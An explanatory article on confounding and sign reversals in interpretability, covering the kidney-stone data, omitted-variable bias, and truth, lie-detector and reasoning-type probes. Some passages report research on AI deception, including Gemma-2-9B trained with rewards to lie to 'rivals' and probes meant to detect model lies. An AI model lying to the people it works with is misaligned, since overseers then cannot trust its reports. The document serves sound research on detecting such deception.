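# Confounding and sign reversals in interpretability claims about neural networks

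## Confounding, sign reversals and the interpretability methods they affect

Interpretability research tries to explain the behaviour of neural networks by examining what they compute internally. Its findings are usually associations between two things, such as a pattern of numbers inside a network and the concept of truth, or a property of a response and the score the response receives. An association can shrink, disappear or change sign when a researcher holds another variable fixed, such as the format of the prompt or the length of the response. Karl Pearson and George Yule described this problem around 1900, and most people now know it as Simpson's paradox. The remedies statisticians have since developed also apply to neural networks, although deciding what counts as a variable is more complicated there.

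### The methods and the claims they support

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and passes them through a stack of layers. An *activation* is the vector of numbers the network computes at a given layer and token position. Researchers often treat a *direction* in the space of these vectors as representing a concept, assuming that activations lie further along it when the concept is present. Activations alone support only descriptive claims about what the network computed on particular inputs.

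A *linear probe* is a linear classifier or regression fitted to a layer's activations to predict a property of the input, such as whether a sentence is true. If it succeeds on examples outside its training data, the property is decodable from that layer, but the network may not use it.

A *steering vector* is a direction that researchers add to a model's activations while it runs, to change its behaviour. Because this is an intervention, a reliable change in the output supports a causal claim, but only about that vector, at that strength, on prompts like the ones tested. *Ablation* is also an intervention, in which researchers remove a component's activation or overwrite it with another value and see what changes. A drop in performance shows that the component mattered under that particular replacement, but not whether other components could have performed the same function.

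*Attribution* uses a number to credit an input feature or network component with part of an output. The credit is always relative to what the output would have been without that feature or component, so the method has to specify what "without" means.

A *reward model* is a network that scores responses as a proxy for human preferences when developers train or evaluate other models. Because it is a network, it is more an object of study than a tool. Even if longer responses get higher scores, a researcher who claims that the model rewards length needs evidence that the score would rise if length alone increased.

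In *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise*, Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026) sort interpretability claims by Judea Pearl's "causal ladder", whose rungs are associations, effects of interventions, and counterfactuals about a single case. They use refusal as an example. If the activations at a layer predict whether a model will refuse a request, refusal is decodable there. If overwriting those activations changes the refusal rate, the layer influences refusal under the tested conditions. Average effects do not settle the counterfactual question of whether the model would have refused one particular harmful request had its activations been different. The researchers annotated 186 claims from 50 papers and judged that roughly half could be read as claiming more than their methods supported. They call these potential gaps because the figure depends on how one reads verbs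 such as "encodes".

Lin and Liu (2026), in *Position*, searched the text of ten interpretability papers for a section stating the assumptions under which a causal claim follows from the evidence, and found none. Two coders also found none in a set of thirty papers, but they worked only from titles, abstracts and publication details, where such a section is very unlikely to appear.

### Simpson's paradox in the kidney-stone data

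The best-known real example is a medical study, *Comparison of treatment of renal calculi by open surgery, percutaneous nephrolithotomy* (Charig et al., 1986), which compared 350 patients who had open surgery for kidney stones (treatment A) with 350 who had percutaneous nephrolithotomy, a keyhole procedure (treatment B). A treatment counted as a success if, three months later, the stones were gone or smaller than 2 mm.

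| | Treatment A (open surgery) | Treatment B (keyhole) |
|---|---|---|
| Small stones | 81 of 87 (93%) | 234 of 270 (87%) |
| Large stones | 192 of 263 (73%) | 55 of 80 (69%) |
| All patients | 273 of 350 (78%) | 289 of 350 (83%) |

Treatment A had a higher success rate than treatment B for both small and large stones, but a lower rate overall. Each treatment's overall rate is an average of its small-stone and large-stone rates, weighted by how many patients had each size. Three quarters of the patients who had treatment A had large stones, compared with fewer than a quarter of those who had treatment B, so A's overall rate is close to its large-stone rate and B's is close to its small-stone rate. A's overall rate is lower because large stones are harder to treat by either method.

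A doctor choosing a treatment should go by the success rates within each stone size, because stone size preceded the treatment and influenced both the choice of treatment and, independently, the outcome. As Léon Bottou's note *Confounding* explains, doctors at the time avoided open surgery, with its risk of complications, except for very large stones. The overall rates therefore mix the effectiveness of each treatment with the difficulty of its cases. If both treatments had faced the mix of cases found among all 700 patients (51% small stones, 49% large) and kept their success rates for each size, A would have succeeded in 83% of cases and B in 78%, reversing the order of the original overall rates.

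Peng Ding's textbook *A First Course in Causal Inference* (2023) shows why the puzzle goes away once the question is causal. The effect of a treatment on a patient is the difference between that patient's outcomes with and without it. The average effect in the whole population is then the average of the subgroup effects, weighted by subgroup size, and the same weights apply to outcomes with and without treatment. If the average effect is positive for both small and large stones, it must be positive overall, so only associations can reverse.

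The conclusion that treatment A is better still assumes that no other confounder is at work. Bottou points out that the availability of an experienced surgeon could have influenced both the choice of treatment and its result, and nobody can tell from these records whether adjusting for it would reverse the conclusion again. Dai and Wang (2025), in *Simpson's Paradox with Any Given Number of Factors*, prove that for any number of additional factors there is a distribution in which the conclusion reverses each time another factor is included. In their example, one treatment leads by 80% to 60% overall, trails in both subgroups after the first factor is included, leads in all four after the second, and trails in all eight after the third. Assigning treatments at random avoids this problem because the assignment doesn't depend on the surgeon or the stone.

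### The regression version

Many of the quantities in interpretability are continuous, and researchers fit lines to them instead of splitting tables. Suppose that

Y = bX + aZ + error,

where the error is uncorrelated with X and Z. Here b is the slope of Y on X with Z held fixed. Now leave Z out and regress Y on X alone. The slope of that regression is the covariance of X and Y divided by the variance of X, and putting the equation for Y into it gives

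cov(X, Y) / var(X) = b + a · cov(X, Z) / var(X) = b + ad,

where d is the slope of Z on X. Ding's *Linear Model and Extensions* (2024) presents this as Cochran's formula, after the statistician William Cochran, who himself credited it to Ronald Fisher. The term ad is the omitted-variable bias. The sign reverses exactly when ad has the opposite sign to b and is larger in size. If ad equals −b the association vanishes, and if either a or d is zero, omitting Z does no harm to the slope.

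Suppose a reward model adds 1 point for each unit of politeness and subtracts 3 for each unit of length, and each additional unit of politeness comes with half a unit more length on average. Regressing the score on politeness alone gives a coefficient of 1 − 3 × 0.5 = −0.5, so the model appears to subtract points for politeness even though it adds them.

The kidney-stone data fit the same formula. Let X be 1 for treatment A, Z be 1 for a large stone and Y be 1 for success. Ordinary least squares gives b = 0.054 and a = −0.190, and the share of large stones was higher under treatment A by d = 0.523. So b + ad is −0.046, which is the deficit of almost five percentage points in the bottom row of the table.

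These differences can be very large. In Ding's reanalysis of data on a job-training programme, participants earned 8,506 dollars less than non-participants in the simple regression, but 1,068 dollars more after adjustment for the other recorded variables. The positive estimate is imprecise, with a standard error of 554 dollars. *The Effect of Omitted Variables on the Sign of Regression Coefficients* (Masten and Poirier, 2022) shows that, by one robustness measure economists often report, omitted variables can flip a coefficient's sign much more easily than they can bring it to zero.

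A predictor that correlates positively with the outcome can also have a negative coefficient. Nickerson and Brown (2019), in *Simpson's Paradox is suppression, but Lord's Paradox is neither*, show that with two predictors and all correlations positive, this happens to the weaker predictor when the correlation between the predictors exceeds the ratio of the weaker predictor's correlation with the outcome to the stronger's. For example, if the predictors correlate with the outcome at 0.44 and 0.10 and with each other at 0.60, the ratio is 0.23 and the standardised coefficients are 0.59 and −0.26. A probe fitted to thousands of correlated activation values can easily have such negative weights.

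### Which variables to control

Holding Z fixed was right for stone size, but it is a mistake for other causal structures, which differ in the direction of their arrows from cause to effect.

A *confounder* of X and Y is a variable Z that causes both (X ← Z → Y). It creates or distorts the association between X and Y, so an estimate of X's effect on Y has to control for it. Stone size is one example. Joshi and colleagues describe a similar case in a neural network, where activations at some layer predict refusal, but an earlier layer encodes another concept that influences both.

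A *mediator* Z lies on the causal path from X to Y (X → Z → Y), so controlling for it removes part of the effect the researcher wanted to measure. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Simpson’s Paradox* (2021) gives the example of birth control pills, which promote thrombosis through a chemical in the blood but also reduce it by preventing pregnancy, which itself causes thrombosis. A researcher who wants the pill's net effect should not control for pregnancy. Measuring only the effect through the blood chemical requires holding pregnancy fixed and accounting for anything that influences both pregnancy and thrombosis. In a network, the layers between a steered activation and the output are mediators, and freezing them blocks the part of the effect that passes through them.

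A *collider* is a variable that two others cause (X → Z ← Y). It creates no association between its causes by itself, but conditioning on it can make unrelated causes correlate. Suppose a filter keeps responses that are polite, accurate or both, and the two qualities are unrelated among all responses. Any impolite response that the filter keeps must be accurate, so politeness and accuracy correlate negatively among the kept responses. Selecting data by a collider has the same effect as controlling for it in a regression, and is easier to overlook.

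An *effect modifier* Z changes the size or sign of X's effect on Y. In a diagram, it is drawn as an arrow from Z to the arrow between X and Y. For example, swallowing an acid poison usually kills, unless the victim has also swallowed an alkali that neutralises it. If Z is unrelated to X, researchers don't need to control for it to get an unbiased estimate of the average effect. But to learn for which people or prompts the effect holds, they have to estimate it separately at each value of Z.

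Pearl's back-door criterion gives a general rule for these cases. A set of controls is enough to estimate the total effect of X on Y if it contains nothing that X influences, directly or indirectly, and blocks every path between X and Y that begins with an arrow into X.

The rule requires a causal diagram, which the data do not supply. Both X → Z → Y and X ← Z → Y imply that X and Y are associated and that the association disappears given Z. No statistic computed from the three variables can distinguish the two diagrams, even though Z should be controlled for only in the second. Checking whether a coefficient shrinks after adjustment does not help either, since *Regression adjustment for causal inference* notes that this can happen with a confounder, a mediator, a collider or a variable that is none of these. A variable's role can also depend on which effect is being estimated. If A influences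 both Z and Y, and Z influences Y, then A is a confounder for the effect of Z on Y, while Z is a mediator for the effect of A on Y. *The curse of dimensionality*, an epidemiological study of childhood diarrhoea, concludes that each effect needs its own regression.

Sometimes the combined data are more reliable than the data split into groups. Between 1992 and 2002, the average verbal score on the SAT, an American college admission test, rose from 501 to 516, but the average fell within every band of school grades. Among A+ students, it fell from 619 to 607. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy attributes the pattern to grade inflation. As schools graded more generously, the best students in each band moved up to the next, which lowered the average in both bands. Because grading changed over the decade, controlling for grades would lead to the wrong conclusion that students were getting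 worse.

### A control that reverses any coefficient

Jiahai Feng's essay *Simpson's paradox* takes the dependence on controls to its limit. Feng, who works on interpretability, wrote it after attending Ding's course. Start from any fitted regression Y = bX + aZ + error with a different from zero. A colleague objects that Z is the wrong control, and that the right one is

Z′ = Z + 2(b/a)X.

Regress Y on X and Z′, and the coefficient on X is −b. The proof is one substitution:

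bX + aZ = bX + a(Z′ − 2(b/a)X) = −bX + aZ′.

Both sides give the same predictions and errors, so if the left side was the best linear fit, the right side is too. For example, with b = 2 and a = 4, Z′ is Z + X, and 2X + 4Z becomes −2X + 4Z′. This compares two sets of controls, whereas Simpson's paradox compares having a control with having none. Feng also covers that case: if b₁ is the slope of Y on X alone, controlling for Z + ((b + b₁)/a)X gives X a coefficient of −b₁. More generally, adding kX to Z changes the coefficient of X from b to b − ak, so a suitable k can produce any coefficient.

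A good reply is that the back-door criterion excludes controls that X influences, and X influences Z′ because Z′ contains X. In the example with b = 2, raising X by one unit while holding Z + X fixed requires lowering Z by one unit, which lowers the outcome by 4 and leaves a net change of −2. The coefficient correctly describes the effect of changing both variables at once, but that is a strange effect to ask about. This reply settles the kidney stone case, because stone size is a real property that a doctor can measure before choosing a treatment, while "stone size plus twice the treatment" is an artificial mixture.

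The reply is much weaker for a network. Suppose that X and Z are coordinates along two directions in the same layer, and that another researcher describes the same plane by X and Z′. Both descriptions carry the same information, and the network computes X, Z and Z′ from the previous layer, so nothing marks Z as the natural variable and Z′ as the mixture. Joshi and colleagues make the general point about methods that learn features by reconstructing activations. If reconstruction is the only objective, any invertible remixing of the features does equally well, so one solution might separate speech from music while another blends them.

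Researchers add constraints to narrow the choice. A sparse autoencoder, for instance, is a second network that rewrites each activation as a combination of a few features from a large dictionary. But Lin and Liu cite an experiment by Leask and colleagues in which about a third of the features in a larger dictionary were missing from a smaller one trained on the same data. This is evidence that the list of variables depends on the dictionary size the researcher picked, but it doesn't show that any remixing would work equally well. The problem is most serious for directions, because the architecture at least defines layers and attention heads (the components that move information between token positions) in advance.

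Even when researchers can intervene on the activations, they need to specify what they hold fixed when they make a claim about the effect of X. "Raise X by one and keep Z fixed" and "raise X by one and keep Z′ fixed" describe two different vectors that a researcher could add to the activations. Both raise the reading of X by one, but if Y depends on the two coordinates as in the regression, one vector raises Y by b and the other lowers it by b.

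Determinism makes confounding worse. In a fixed network, the input determines every activation, so the data vary only in the ways the researcher varied the prompts. Holding an entire earlier layer fixed removes all variation from the later ones. If positive sentiment and a certain topic always occur together in the prompts, no analysis of the resulting activations can separate them. Feng remarks that when everything is, strictly speaking, perfectly correlated, it is often unclear which variables to control, manipulate or measure. Researchers can separate sentiment from topic by writing prompts in which the two vary independently, but only if they have thought of both.

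### Four outcomes to keep apart

"Simpson's paradox" is usually too specific a name for a finding that fails to hold up under a further control. In a *strict Simpson's reversal*, the association has one sign in the whole data and the opposite sign in every subgroup, as with the kidney stones. This requires a third variable fairly strongly associated with both X and Y. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy cites simulations in which at most about 3% of randomly generated tables showed a reversal, but warns that real data are not random tables and that researchers can divide them along many dimensions.

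An association can also vanish, rather than reverse, when the confounder is held fixed. People who sleep in their clothes tend to wake with a headache, but among people who drank the same amount the night before, the association is gone. The original association was real but came entirely from the drinking. An association can also appear only within subgroups. In an example Edward Simpson published in 1951, half of the treated patients and half of the untreated ones recovered, but the treatment was associated with better recovery among men and among women separately.

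An effect can differ in sign between subgroups without any confounding, even in a perfectly randomised experiment, when Z is an effect modifier. *De-paradox Tree* (Teng and Lin, 2026) counts this as a second form of Simpson's paradox and illustrates it with a hypothetical training programme that helps older participants but not younger ones. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy keeps the two forms separate, which is more useful for interpretability because the remedies differ. A confounded association needs adjustment, after which one number may be enough. If the effect truly differs between subgroups, any overall figure depends on the mix of prompts in the test set.

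The remaining outcome is a *mismatch between detecting and causing*. A direction can separate true sentences from false ones with high accuracy and yet have no effect, or the wrong effect, when a researcher adds it to the activations. In the same way, a barometer predicts storms, but moving its needle by hand does not change the weather. Joshi and colleagues point to probes that classify well even though steering along the same direction does not reliably change behaviour. The two measurements can both be correct because they have different *estimands*, the exact quantities a study sets out to estimate. Probing measures how well the activations predict a label, while steering measures how much the output changes under an intervention. A cleaner data set can improve the estimate of predictive accuracy without making it a better estimate of the intervention's effect.

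## Truth probes that invert on negated statements

A probe that could tell whether a model treats a statement as true would help catch models that assert what they internally represent as false. Several groups reported such probes in 2022 and 2023. Collin Burns and colleagues found a direction without labels, using pairs of statements with opposite truth values, while Amos Azaria and Tom Mitchell trained a small non-linear classifier on labelled statements. In *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models*, Levinstein and Herrmann (2023) tested both methods and found that they failed in very basic ways. Classifiers trained on affirmative statements, such as "Berlin is the capital of Germany", failed on statements containing "not". Levinstein and Herrmann also argued on conceptual grounds that these methods would probably not measure a model's beliefs even if it had some.

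### The truth direction

Later that year, Marks and Tegmark (2023) argued for a "truth direction" in *The Geometry of Truth*, using sets of short, unambiguous statements. These sets placed cities in countries, translated Spanish words or compared numbers, and two of them also had negated versions. They recorded the activations of LLaMA-2 models with 7, 13 and 70 billion parameters at the end of each statement. In the two larger models, true and false statements on one topic separated clearly when plotted in two dimensions, and probes often transferred between topics. For example, probes trained on number comparisons labelled over 95% of the Spanish translations correctly.

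They also added a probe's direction to the activations while the model read a false translation, or subtracted it for a true one, and measured how far the model's verdict of "TRUE" or "FALSE" moved. On their scale, 0 means no effect and 1 means that the model called false statements true as confidently as it called true ones true. In the 13-billion-parameter model, the difference between the mean activations of true and false city statements, including negated ones, scored 0.85 for turning false into true and 0.97 for the reverse.

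This is good evidence that the direction influences the verdict, but weaker evidence that it represents truth. The test used only affirmative translations. A direction derived from non-factual text, which separated only likely from unlikely final words, scored 0.70 and 0.54 on the same test. Marks and Tegmark suggest that this second direction worked because true translations are also much more probable as text.

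Tracking truth could plausibly help a model predict text. In *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models*, Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues (2025) trained a one-layer toy model on data where true statements tend to occur near other true statements, and false ones near false ones, so telling them apart helps to predict the text that follows. The model first memorised individual facts and only much later began to separate true from false linearly.

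### What "not" does to the labels

An affirmative sentence that places a city in a country is true exactly when the two names belong together, as Paris and France do. A probe that detects only this association will therefore get every affirmative sentence right. Adding "not" reverses the truth of the sentence but leaves the association unchanged, so the same probe will get every negated sentence wrong.

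Marks and Tegmark called this possible confounder "close association". They also measured a related quantity, the log probability that LLaMA-2-70B assigns to the text. It correlated with truth at 0.85 for affirmative city statements and 0.95 for affirmative translations, but at −0.63 and −0.89 for the negated versions. After "The city of Paris is not in", the model still assigns France the highest probability of any country.

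Association is a confounder because the choice of names fixes it before any negation is applied, it helps determine whether the sentence is true, and it can affect the activations on its own. In principle, the right control is therefore to hold association fixed while varying truth. Affirmative sentences alone do not allow this, because truth and association always coincide in them.

### Two directions and the sign of the score

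Bürger, Hamprecht and Nadler (2024), in *Truth is Universal*, explained the failure with a two-dimensional subspace. One direction, t_G, separates true from false statements in the same way whether or not they are negated. Along the other, t_P, true and false statements switch sides depending on polarity, meaning whether the sentence is affirmative or negated.

Let τ be +1 for a true statement and −1 for a false one, and let p be +1 for an affirmative statement and −1 for a negated one. Leaving out noise and any shift shared by all statements of one polarity, the activation is

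τ t_G + τp t_P.

The product τp is +1 for "Paris is in France" and "Paris is not in France", and −1 for the same two sentences with "Canada" in place of "France". In simple statements like these, t_P is therefore a direction that tracks whether the city and the country are associated.

Now fit a probe to affirmative statements by taking the difference between the mean activations of the true and the false ones. With p = +1 this difference is 2(t_G + t_P), so the probe points along t_G + t_P. If the two directions are orthogonal, it scores affirmative statements at τ(|t_G|² + |t_P|²), which always has the right sign. Its score for a negated statement is

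(t_G + t_P) · (τ t_G − τ t_P) = τ(|t_G|² − |t_P|²).

The probe works on negated statements if t_G is longer than t_P, gives no information if they are equally long, and inverts if t_P is longer. A shift shared by all negated statements changes their scores equally, so it does not affect their ranking. The table gives the scores for |t_G| = 1 and |t_P| = 2.

| Statement | Truth (τ) | Association (τp) | Score of the affirmative-only probe |
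|---|---|---|---|
| Paris is in France | +1 | +1 | +5 |
| Paris is in Canada | −1 | −1 | −5 |
| Paris is not in France | −1 | +1 | +3 |
| Paris is not in Canada | +1 | −1 | −3 |

This is the omitted-variable formula b + ad again, with truth as X, association as the omitted Z and the probe's score as Y. Here b is |t_G|² and a is |t_P|². The slope d of association on truth is +1 among affirmative statements and −1 among negated ones, so the slope of score on truth is b + a for the former and b − a for the latter. When all four kinds of statement are equally common, d is 0 and the overall slope is b. The slope of score on truth is thus positive overall and among affirmative statements, and reverses only among negated ones. Polarity is therefore an effect modifier for this probe's score, and the case is not a strict Simpson's reversal. The problem would be hard to see in a test set with few negated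 statements.

The algebra also shows that the remedy is a *crossed design*, a data set in which two factors vary independently so that every combination occurs. With equal numbers of all four kinds of statement, the t_P terms cancel in the difference of means, leaving only t_G. Bürger and colleagues used this idea to build a classifier called TTPD (Training of Truth and Polarity Direction). According to *The Trilemma of Truth in Large Language Models* (Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad, 2025), TTPD finds one direction for truth and another for polarity, projects each activation onto both, and fits a final classifier to the two coordinates. The polarity coordinate lets the classifier correct for the shared shift.

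*Truth is Universal* reports 94% accuracy for TTPD on simple statements. A harder test used scenarios in which the model itself produced lies after some preliminary context. TTPD detected these with 95% accuracy, compared with 79% (± 8 points) for logistic regression and 73% (± 12 points) for the method of Burns and colleagues.

### How the inversion depends on the layer

Bürger and colleagues analysed a single layer of each model. Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026), in *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, trained a separate probe at every layer of four Llama and Gemma models with 2 to 9 billion parameters. The first three of their nine tasks are city statements, negated city statements and conjunctions of two city statements. The next three require counting how many cities in a list belong to a country, and the last three are equations with one, two or three operations. They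 measured performance by AUROC, the probability that a probe ranks a random true statement above a random false one. An AUROC of 0.5 is chance, and 0 means that the probe ranks every false statement above every true one.

In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, which has 32 layers, probes trained on affirmative statements about cities classified new affirmative statements almost perfectly from layer 4 onwards. On negated statements, the same probes had an AUROC close to 0 in layers 4 to 10, but in the middle layers they classified both kinds well.

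The researchers then estimated how much of the truth-related variance in the activations lies along each of Bürger's directions. At layer 7 the share was about 0.38 for t_P and 0.1 for t_G. If these shares are proportional to squared lengths, t_P was about twice as long as t_G, as in the table above. At layer 12, the one Bürger and colleagues had studied, each direction accounted for about 0.33, and by layer 16 the share for t_G was larger than the share for t_P. Poulis and colleagues conclude that the two-dimensional picture describes a transitional stage in the model's processing.

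Marks and Tegmark had seen the same progression in LLaMA-2-13B without measuring the two components. In its early layers, affirmative and negated city statements separated along opposite directions, then along roughly perpendicular ones, and finally along the same one. These are the three cases of the formula, since the affirmative truth direction is t_G + t_P and the negated one is t_G − t_P. If t_G and t_P are orthogonal, the cosine of the angle between the affirmative and negated directions is

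(|t_G|² − |t_P|²) / (|t_G|² + |t_P|²),

which rises from near −1 through 0 towards +1 as t_G takes over.

Poulis and colleagues' description of the early probes as capturing sentence polarity is slightly misleading. All affirmative statements have the same polarity, so a probe that detected only polarity could not separate the true ones from the false ones. Association fits the results better, because a probe that tracked it would score perfectly on affirmative statements and produce inverted scores on negated ones.

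The wording of the prompt, like polarity, can change a probe's direction. When the researchers put "Is the following correct?" before a statement and "Answer:" after it, the probes for simple facts became almost orthogonal to those for the bare statements. The added text also improved some transfer. Probes for two-operation arithmetic, which had transferred only weakly to simple facts, now reached an average AUROC of 0.96 on them. When the researchers kept the question but left out "Answer:", the directions stayed close to those for bare statements. Probes for evaluation awareness also depend on the prompt.

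Probes also transferred poorly from easier statements to harder ones. A probe trained on statements of the form "Exactly 2 of the following cities are in France", with two cities listed, had an AUROC of only 0.57 when the list had five cities. A probe trained on the five-city statements reached 0.82, so their truth was decodable, but not along the direction that worked for two cities. Performance already fell when the list grew from two cities to three. With two, a model can check each city separately instead of counting. But longer lists also make longer sentences, and Poulis and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot rule out an effect of length.

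### Is the fault in the model or in the probe?

Bao, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Probing the Geometry of Truth*, dispute that poor probing methods explain the failure on negation. They trained four kinds of probe on affirmative statements about six topics and tested them on the negated versions, in eight Llama models. The number of topics on which the probes succeeded rose with the capability of the model:

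| Model | Topics with successful transfer to negation |
|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B, base and chat | 0 of 6 |
| Llama-2-13B, base and chat | 4 of 6 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, base and instruct | 4 of 6 |
| Llama-3.1-70B, base | 5 of 6 |
| Llama-3.1-70B, instruct | 6 of 6 |

The kind of probe made little difference in the more capable models. Bao and colleagues infer that weaker models lack a consistent truth direction and that simple probes find one where it exists. They also ruled out that the direction was an artifact of the probes. On a version of Llama-3.1-8B with random weights, the probes' AUROC for affirmative statements was between 0.50 and 0.58, compared with 1.0 for the trained model.

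The trend with capability is informative, but the conclusion about weaker models goes too far. Bao and colleagues set a low bar for success, an AUROC above 0.5, and counted everything else as failure. Failures therefore include both an AUROC of 0.5, where the probe's score contains no information about truth, and an AUROC of 0, where the score separates true from false statements perfectly but with the wrong sign. They also used only one layer per model. For Llama-3.1-8B this was layer 12 in the base version and layer 13 in the instruct version, right beside the point where Poulis and colleagues found t_G and t_P equally strong. The formula predicts a score near zero there, so mixed results across topics are unsurprising, and the conclusion might have been different a few layers later.

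A probe trained only on affirmative statements can fail on negated ones even when a general truth direction exists. Vicidomini (2026), in *The Anatomy of a Truth Direction*, found such a case in Qwen2.5-1.5B, a model much smaller than any that Bao and colleagues tested. About halfway through the network, a direction calculated only from affirmative statements had an AUROC of 0.981 on affirmative facts and 0.079 on negated ones. The general direction, calculated from both kinds of statement, reached 0.954 on the negated facts.

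The cosine between the affirmative and negated truth directions was −0.415, so by the formula above, t_P was about 1.6 times as long as t_G. Vicidomini also extracted the main direction of variation between true and false sentences from pairs of both polarities, without telling the algorithm which pairs were negated. This direction had a cosine of 0.959 with t_P and only 0.157 with t_G. The strongest truth-related signal in this small model therefore changes sign under negation, but the general signal is also present. The polarity results come from this model alone.

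Both sides of the dispute are therefore partly right. The length of t_P relative to t_G depends on the model and the layer, and it seems to fall with scale and depth. But the probe includes t_P because of the choice to train it on affirmative statements.

### What training on both polarities leaves open

Marks and Tegmark had already found that training on statements together with their opposites improved transfer. For city statements, most of the gain came from negated translations. Adding "smaller than" statements to "larger than" statements also raised accuracy on other topics, but it made the 13-billion-parameter model's directions less effective in the intervention test.

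A crossed design separates truth only from the features it crosses with truth. Negation separates truth from association because it reverses only truth. It cannot separate truth from a feature that it also reverses. For example, "Paris is not in Canada" is true, but it is also commonly believed and easy to verify. Marks and Tegmark accept that they cannot distinguish truth from these alternatives using their simple, uncontroversial statements.

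Compliance with instructions is another such feature. When a prompt asks a model to state a fact, a true answer complies and a false one does not, whether or not it contains "not". In *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (2026), von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues, including Bürger, tested probes on Llama 3.3 70B using true answers that broke an instruction and false answers that followed it. In one example, the prompt asks for 7 + 6 in square brackets, but the correct answer appears in round brackets and the wrong answer, 11, in square ones. Two probes trained on both affirmative and negated statements had AUROCs of 0.070 and 0.105 on this test, almost as inverted as a probe trained only on affirmative statements is on negated ones.

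The researchers used the same kind of remedy as before, adding training questions with an instruction always to give the wrong answer, so that complying now meant answering falsely. The new probe scored 1.000 on the compliance test, but the added data was designed to break the link between truth and compliance. Its performance on false statements that the model made while playing characters such as a flat-earther is better evidence. When true and false answers followed the same role-play prompt, it scored 0.976, compared with 0.607 and 0.885 for the two earlier probes.

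*The Truth Was Never Gone* (Jayabahu, 2026) calls the general problem "perfect aliasing". In its experiment, a prompt states a secret bit, 0 or 1, which the model should report correctly to an ally and falsely to a rival. With allies, the true bit and the prescribed answer are always the same, so a probe fitted to those conversations could be detecting either. With rivals, they are always opposite, so the probe's AUROC for truth and its AUROC for the prescribed answer must sum to 1. The same arithmetic applies to negation, where Vicidomini's AUROC of 0.079 for truth is an AUROC of 0.921 for association.

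Jayabahu trained Gemma-2-9B with rewards until it lied to rivals on every test trial. A truth probe fitted to the ally conversations then scored 0.006 on the rival conversations at the final layer, but a probe fitted to both kinds scored 1.000 on the same activations. The second probe had about twice as many training examples, and it may have read a stored copy of the input, because the prompt states the bit. Even so, its score shows that the information was still in the activations. Without that comparison, the first probe's score could be taken as evidence that the model had learned to hide the truth or had stopped representing it.

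Aliasing makes an inversion possible but not certain. In two other models, which gave rivals the same answer regardless of the bit, the ally-only probes scored 0.815 and 0.969. This agrees with the algebra, in which the sign depends on both the labels and the relative strength of the two signals.

In *Exploring the generalization of LLM truth directions on conversational formats*, Ichmoukhamedov and Martens (2025) found that truth directions transferred well between short conversations ending in a lie but poorly to longer ones. Von Klinski and colleagues tested another probe on Gemma 4 31B. It reads the activations at the model's answer to "Did you lie?" and was nearly perfect on their tests for compliance, text likelihood and the beliefs of a role-played character. But its AUROC was 0.171 when true and false answers followed the same role-play prompt, and none of the three confounders they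 had identified explains that result.

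## Probes for types of reasoning and the control that removed the label

Negated statements show whether a truth probe has learned truth or association, because the two differ in such statements. *Linear Probes Detect Task Format, Not Reasoning Mode* (Sahoo, Jain and colleagues, 2026) used data in which the property of interest and its confounder always vary together, so the paper's control removed both.

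One study tested whether a language model represents three types of reasoning differently. Deduction draws a conclusion that must be true if the premises are, induction generalises from examples, and abduction chooses the best explanation for an observation. The study gave Qwen3-14B, a 40-layer model, 250 problems of each type, with each type taken from a different benchmark.

| Type | Benchmark | Format | Model's accuracy |
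|---|---|---|---|
| Deductive | LogiQA 2.0 | Passage and question, four options | 73.2% |
| Inductive | ARC-Challenge | Science question, four options | 93.6% |
| Abductive | αNLI | Two observations, two options | 91.2% |

A linear probe on the activations at the end of the prompt predicted the type of reasoning with 100% accuracy at layer 32. A probe for the benchmark necessarily did equally well, because Sahoo and colleagues had assigned each problem's type of reasoning according to its benchmark. They then fitted a regression that predicts the activations from the benchmark, the number of answer options and the length of the model's response. New probes trained on the residuals, the part of the activations that the regression does not predict, scored about 33.5%, close to the 33.3% expected by chance. They concluded that the separation between types of reasoning comes entirely from format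 and that no geometry specific to reasoning remains.

### What regressing out the benchmark does

A regression on the benchmark alone predicts each problem's activation to be the average for its benchmark. The residual is the activation minus that average. Because benchmark and reasoning type coincide, subtracting it also removes the average of each type.

Suppose that one number in the activation measures the type of reasoning perfectly and has nothing to do with format, and that each class has three problems:

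| Type (benchmark) | Activation | Class mean | Residual |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deductive (LogiQA) | 9, 10, 11 | 10 | −1, 0, 1 |
| Inductive (ARC) | 4, 5, 6 | 5 | −1, 0, 1 |
| Abductive (αNLI) | −1, 0, 1 | 0 | −1, 0, 1 |

Two thresholds separate the classes without error before the subtraction. Afterwards, the classes contain identical values, so no probe can beat chance. The residuals would be the same if the number measured vocabulary instead of reasoning.

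Real activations have thousands of dimensions, but the outcome for a linear probe is the same. *LEACE* (2023), a paper on erasing concepts from activations, proves that no linear classifier can get a lower loss than a constant prediction if and only if all classes have the same mean. He, Li and colleagues (2026) point out in *Erasing the Wrong Thing* that when such erasure is audited on the data used to fit the eraser, a probe is at chance by construction. Sahoo and colleagues used ridge regression, which shrinks coefficients and so leaves a little of each class's mean in the activations. With 250 problems per class and a penalty of 1, a common default, the remainder is at most 1/251 of each class's distance from the overall mean.

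Testing the probe on held-out problems does not fix the control. If a regression on the whole data set makes the class means equal, a class whose mean is slightly high in the training set must have a slightly low mean in the test set, which pushes the probe's accuracy below chance. Snoek, Miletić and Scholte (2018), in *How to control for confounds in decoding analyses of neuroimaging data*, found this bias in brain scans and removed it by refitting the regression within each training set. Here, this fix would still equalise the class means in the probe's training data.

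A non-linear probe might well have distinguished the three classes even after their means were removed. Sahoo and colleagues estimated that the classes' activations vary along about 21, 29 and 34 dimensions respectively, and they attribute these differences to format too. But subtracting a class's mean shifts all its activations by the same amount, which doesn't change how many dimensions they vary along, so removing the means cannot account for these differences.

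### The missing overlap

In the regression Y = bX + aZ + error, let X be the type of reasoning, Z the benchmark and Y an activation. If Z always equals X, the equation becomes Y = (a + b)X + error, so the data determine only the sum a + b. Regressing out Z first assigns the whole sum to Z. Regressing out X first would assign it to X, and a researcher could then conclude that the model represents reasoning and ignores format. In the residuals, the probe for the benchmark also fell to about 33.5%, so by the same argument the model would not represent the benchmark either.

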